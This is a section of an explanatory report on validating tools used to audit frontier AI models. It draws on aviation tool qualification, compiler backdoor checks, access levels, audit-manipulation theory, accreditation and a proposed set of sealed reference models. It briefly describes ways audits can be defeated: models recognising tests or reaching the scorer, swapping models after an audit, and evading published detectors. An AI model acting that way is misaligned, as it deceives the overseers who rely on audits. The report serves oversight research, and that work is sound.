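Aircraft software engineers have a formal process for deciding when to trust a tool. DO-330, a standard published in 2011 by the American aviation standards body RTCA, applies when a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody separately verifies its output. The requirements are strictest for tools that could introduce an error into critical flight software. They are lighter for tools that could only miss one, but can become stricter if engineers use the tool's results to justify skipping other checks. Engineers specify what the tool must do, test it under the conditions of use and control its versions.

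An AI developer could apply the same principle. An automated audit that only adds evidence needs less validation than one that replaces human review.

Diverse double-compiling addresses the risk that a tool may contain hidden behavior. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compromised compiler that inserts a back door into other programs. When someone uses it to compile a clean copy of its own source code, it also inserts the attack into the new compiler, so the attack can't be found by reading the source code.

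David A. Wheeler developed a check that uses a second, unrelated compiler. Suppose compiler A was built by compiling its own source code with itself. The validator compiles that source code with the second compiler to produce program X, which should behave like A, though its machine code will usually differ. The validator then uses X to compile A's source code again, producing program Y. If Y is bit-for-bit identical to A, A matches its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same attack.

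| Practice | What it assumes | Whether this holds for AI audit tools |
|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | Engineers can specify the correct output | Mostly for scoring scripts, only partly for graders and auditing agents |
| DO-330 | The tool works in use as it did in testing | Yes for frozen code in the same environment, but a grader may fail on new kinds of output |
| DO-330 | The software being checked doesn't respond to the tool or alter it | Not safely, since a model may recognise a test or reach the scorer |
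| Double-compiling | Readable source code determines what the program does | Yes for ordinary code, but model weights have no equivalent source |
| Double-compiling | The same source and compiler always produce the same program | Achievable for code, but repeated training rarely gives identical weights |
| Double-compiling | The second compiler doesn't contain the same attack | Plausible for compilers, less so for models trained on similar data |

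Double-compiling can protect the ordinary software in an evaluation pipeline, but it wouldn't resolve the concern about Opus 4.6. It shows that a program matches its source code, whereas a model that debugs an evaluation changes the source code itself. A closer equivalent for evaluation code would be to have models from two families write a scorer from the same specification and compare the results. Agreement would be weaker evidence than a bit-for-bit match, because the comparison covers only the outputs tested and both models could misread the specification in the same way.

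## What outside validators can establish

A developer can run every check in the preceding sections on its own systems because it has the weights, the training data and the scoring code. Outsiders can run only the checks the developer's permissions allow. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and detailed account of how much this limits them.

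### Levels of access

Black-box access allows only queries. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect everything inside the model and train it further. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. They object to purely black-box audits because the findings depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and because the auditor can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

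The table applies these levels to the narrower job of validating an audit tool.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether behavioural results recur, and whether a grader agrees with people about the model's outputs | Whether any tool that reads activations works |
| Weights and activations | Random-weight controls, retrained probes, and behaviours planted in copies of the model | Whether the developer trained the model against the tool |
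| Training records | Which tools influenced training, and whether test questions leaked into the data | Whether the records are complete |
| The developer's own audit tools | The error rates of the exact version the developer used | Whether the developer used it the same way in the official audit |

The last row deserves more attention than most discussions of access give it. Outsiders could test Anthropic's natural language autoencoders for false claims because Anthropic had released versions for open models. They cannot repeat that test on the autoencoder Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 unless they have access to that autoencoder and the model's activations.

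Later papers define access levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues don't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes the model's raw output scores in black-box access, while Casper and colleagues treat output probabilities as grey-box. Readers of a report that lists only "grey-box access" can't tell whether the auditors could fine-tune the model, so auditors should list the specific permissions they had.

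More access allows more checks, but it doesn't make the tools better. AuditBench's white-box tools helped its agent on some models and hindered it on others. Lack of time can restrict outsiders as much as lack of access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the nonprofit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biology capabilities but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Nobody can build and check dozens of model organisms in four days, so outsiders have to validate their tools on other models beforehand and hope that the error rates carry over.

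An outsider may also get different results from the developer because of who the tester appears to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment by the nonprofit Transluce that kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work at AI companies. Anyone trying to reproduce a developer's result should therefore give the model the same cues about the tester as the developer did.

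### A formal limit on queries

In one kind of audit, better questions provably don't help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied audits of demographic parity, which requires a system to approve the same share of people in two groups. The auditor knows what type of model the platform uses and can query it a limited number of times. After the audit, the platform may switch to another model, provided that the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. (Otherwise the auditor could catch the switch by asking again.)

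Suppose a lender has 20 applicants, 10 each in groups A and B, and the auditor asks about five from each. The model approves three of the five in both groups, so it looks fair. If the lender's models can fit any pattern of decisions, the lender can switch to one that keeps those ten decisions but approves the other five applicants in group A and rejects the other five in group B. The approval rates are then 80% and 30%, a gap of 50 percentage points in A's favour. The opposite switch creates a gap of 50 points in B's favour, so the audit leaves a 100-point range of possible gaps.

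Choosing a different five wouldn't narrow the range, because the answer about one applicant reveals nothing about the answer for another. Only the share of each group that the auditor asks about makes a difference. If the auditor queries a share a of one group and b of the other, the range of possible gaps is

2 − (a + b)

where 2 stands for the full range from −100 to +100 points. In the example, a and b are both ½, so the range is 1, or 100 points. A random sample with the same shares leaves exactly the same range as the cleverest choice of questions. To get the range below 10 points with equal shares, the auditor would have to query more than 95% of each group.

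This limit applies when the platform switches models after the audit. Random sampling still measures the current model well. With 400 people from each group, the 95% margin of error for the gap is at most about 7 points. But if each group contains 500,000 people, the same 800 answers would still allow the next model's gap to fall anywhere in a range 1.998 wide.

Few real models can fit every possible pattern. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can match any answers on a limited set of questions and still follow a chosen pattern almost everywhere else. They tested four types of model on three datasets, with the auditor querying 10% of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left the platform little room to manipulate the audit result. On two of the three datasets, the most flexible models let it manipulate the result across almost the full range.

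The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because it covers yes/no decisions about a known, finite population. A language model writes open-ended text and may answer the same prompt differently each time. Skilled questioning can also still be useful despite the theorem. Parity is an average over the whole population, but an auditor looking for sabotage may need only one example. AuditBench's agent also found more hidden behaviours when a second model wrote varied prompts for it.

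The theorem is still a useful warning that an auditor can learn about untested prompts from tested ones only by assuming that something connects the model's behaviour on the two. A developer could break that connection without retraining, by storing the audited answers and sending all other requests to a different model. An auditor with access to the weights could record a cryptographic hash of them. If the auditor can then confirm that the deployed system runs the same file and nothing else, the developer can't make the switch unnoticed. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also breaks the connection, but a hash can't reveal this because the weights are the same in tests and in use.

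### Who validates the tools

When an auditor runs a deception probe on a new model and reports no deception, the result is hard to interpret unless someone has validated the probe, for example by running it on 60 models with known answers and counting its mistakes. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few resources for AI evaluation present evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

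Other industries have institutions for this kind of validation. Accreditation bodies check testing laboratories against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Separate standards cover producers of reference materials, which are samples with known properties, and organisers of proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and the organiser compares their results. European Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI and REGIONS June 2026* (2026) records that Austria's accreditation body gained recognition in both fields in May 2026. ILAC, an international association of accreditation bodies, has a policy on how its members should use proficiency tests.

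Some outside validation already covers software that makes judgements about people. According to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*, the French accreditation body has accredited a laboratory that tests biometric systems. A laboratory testing face recognition knows whose face is in each picture, but nobody has equivalent knowledge about a commercial model's hidden aims.

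Comparing laboratories reveals a kind of error that no single laboratory can measure. Suppose repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of r, and the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of L. For the average of n runs from a randomly chosen laboratory, the standard deviation is

√(L² + r²/n)

Suppose results vary between laboratories with a standard deviation (L) of 4 percentage points, and between runs in the same laboratory with a standard deviation (r) of 2. A single run then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Averaging a hundred runs from one laboratory reduces this only to about 4.0, because all the runs share that laboratory's bias.

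Government institutes have come closest to such a comparison for AI through joint exercises. In the first, in 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model on two evaluation platforms. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, from 2025, and notes that earlier exercises showed that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

In one half of the third exercise, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran the same baseline on two open models, using 119 hacking tasks. Each institute then varied different settings, such as the limit on the length of a run. The shared baseline resembled an inter-laboratory comparison, but its purpose was to align the set-ups and learn about methods. Because the settings differed in the later runs, those runs can't show how much the institutes would disagree on an identical test. Institutes could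 also agree because they share a fault. Agents ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, and institutes that used the same faulty machine would all record the same failure.

Two accounts of this exercise differ on which model did worse when its answers were more random. The full report by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that Model E did worse and Model F was unaffected. UK AISI's summary attributes the decline to Model F.

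The other half of the exercise did validate an audit tool. Two language models judged whether agents had handled fraud and data-leak tasks safely, and people then labelled the same runs. The models disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the people for most languages. Those figures may be too low, because the people could consult the models' verdicts while labelling. But the exercise covered nine languages, and the second model's developer claimed support only for English, so a model better suited to the task might have agreed with the people more often.

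The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide tells evaluators to check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. But it doesn't cover agentic tests, adversarial tests or tests of what models tend to do, which include most of the tools for finding sabotage or hidden goals. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will give particular attention to agentic capabilities.

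The guide also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores or other published evaluations, to detect whether a provider is serving the model badly. This is a sensible check for faults, but it makes the evaluator less independent and carries the same risk of bias as any selective debugging.

Standards bodies have so far been cautious about prescribing methods. NIST, the US standards agency, has outlined a general standard for testing AI but doesn't expect the standard to recommend specific methods. UKAS (2026), Britain's accreditation body, considered the related question of how to treat laboratories and certifiers that use AI in their own work. It concluded that a single set of requirements for all such uses was neither feasible nor appropriate.

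Singapore plans to accredit AI testing firms through a programme, due in the third quarter of 2026, that will list those with the technical knowledge to test AI systems (GovInsider, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, 2026). Accreditation could establish that a firm is competent and follows its procedures. It would provide little evidence of how often a particular deception detector is wrong unless the firm also had to take proficiency tests with that detector.

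### What the rules require

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, contrary to NPR's statement that no law mandates third-party evaluation. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors.

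It is unclear whether any of these three measures requires evidence that audit methods work. A company could hire an independent, registered auditor every year and still get one whose main tool nobody had ever tested on a model with a known answer. To prevent this, a rule would have to require auditors to report the error rates of each tool they rely on, the cases used to measure those rates, and who held the answers to those cases.

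Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that a result should come from the thing being tested, hold outside the test, and be repeatable by someone else. How much the requirement achieves depends on what evidence counts as demonstrating these properties.

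American federal policy is harder to assess. A voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, but it is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it calls for validated tools. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the president in September asking him to publish the framework. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle that covers independent verification, but it is only a discussion draft.

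A weak audit requirement could do harm by making an uninformative audit look official. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system may protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

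### Security, expertise and conflicts of interest

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Someone who stole the weights could use the model without the developer's safeguards, and published details of a detector could help someone train a model to evade it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, but recommends them "where appropriate" and under secure conditions.

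The security problem has partial solutions. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run whatever analysis they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) discusses isolated environments and encrypted connections for this purpose. These arrangements protect the parameters better than they protect trade secrets, since an auditor may learn a lot from the results of an analysis.

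Limited expertise is harder to overcome. NPR quotes an estimate that a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a systems assurance consultancy, says that people with the necessary skills will probably have had some contact with AI companies during their careers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. If he is right, few outside organisations could fully audit a frontier developer.

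Outside validators also have conflicts of interest. When the developer decides who gets access, an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR discloses that free use of AI companies' products and access to their unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations cordial, though it takes no other payment from them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Accenture, whose staff will work inside Anthropic as evaluators, has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to other firms.

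Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such embedded evaluators in September 2026. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Chiodo also worries that auditors will befriend the staff, although he says auditors need access to people more than anything else. Working from outside the company avoids that risk but gives evaluators less chance to talk to staff.

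Strict rules against financial and personal ties to developers would shrink an already small pool of experts. Accepting some conflicts of interest and making their effects measurable may be more practical. An evaluator who wants to please a developer can easily report no problems in a model whose true behaviour nobody knows. That is riskier when a third party has planted hidden behaviours in some of the models and will later reveal them.

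### Sealed reference models

A sealed set of reference models would work like the samples in a proficiency test. It might operate as follows:

1. A custodian, such as a government institute, has specialists build models with planted behaviours and similar models without them. Neither the developer nor the auditors know which is which.
2. The developer or auditor submits a frozen version of the tool, identified by a hash, with a written claim about what it detects.
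3. The custodian runs the tool on the models, scores the readings under a rule fixed in advance, and publishes the error rates for each type of model. The developer can't edit them.
4. When auditors use the tool on a real model, they confirm the hash and cite the published error rates.

Developers could pay into a common fund, so that none of them chooses or pays its own validator. Their weights would stay secret, and the custodian could publish error rates without revealing how the tool works. One team's reference models could also test many tools, which would make better use of scarce experts.

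White-box tools complicate this plan because a probe works only on the model it was fitted to or a closely related one, whereas an auditing agent that uses only chat can question any model. To test a probe for a commercial model, the custodian's specialists would have to plant behaviours in copies of that model, probably inside the developer's own facilities and with de facto white-box access. Because the developer controls the machines there, it would be difficult to keep its staff from learning which behaviours were planted.

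A sealed test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the set contains 20 models and a tool must classify at least 15 correctly. A tool that guesses at random would pass 2.1% of the time, but if somebody submits 50 such tools, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The custodian would therefore have to limit submissions, reveal few details about individual models, and replace the models regularly. Replacements are expensive because showing a low miss rate requires many independent planted behaviours.

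The error rates would apply to real models only as far as the planted behaviours resemble natural ones. If builders always used the same methods, they would encourage tools that detect those methods. A collection of deliberately misaligned models also needs protection from theft. The custodian can make mistakes too, such as labelling a model clean when it has a behaviour nobody planted. A second custodian could build its own set independently, and the two could test the same tools and investigate any large difference between the error rates they find.
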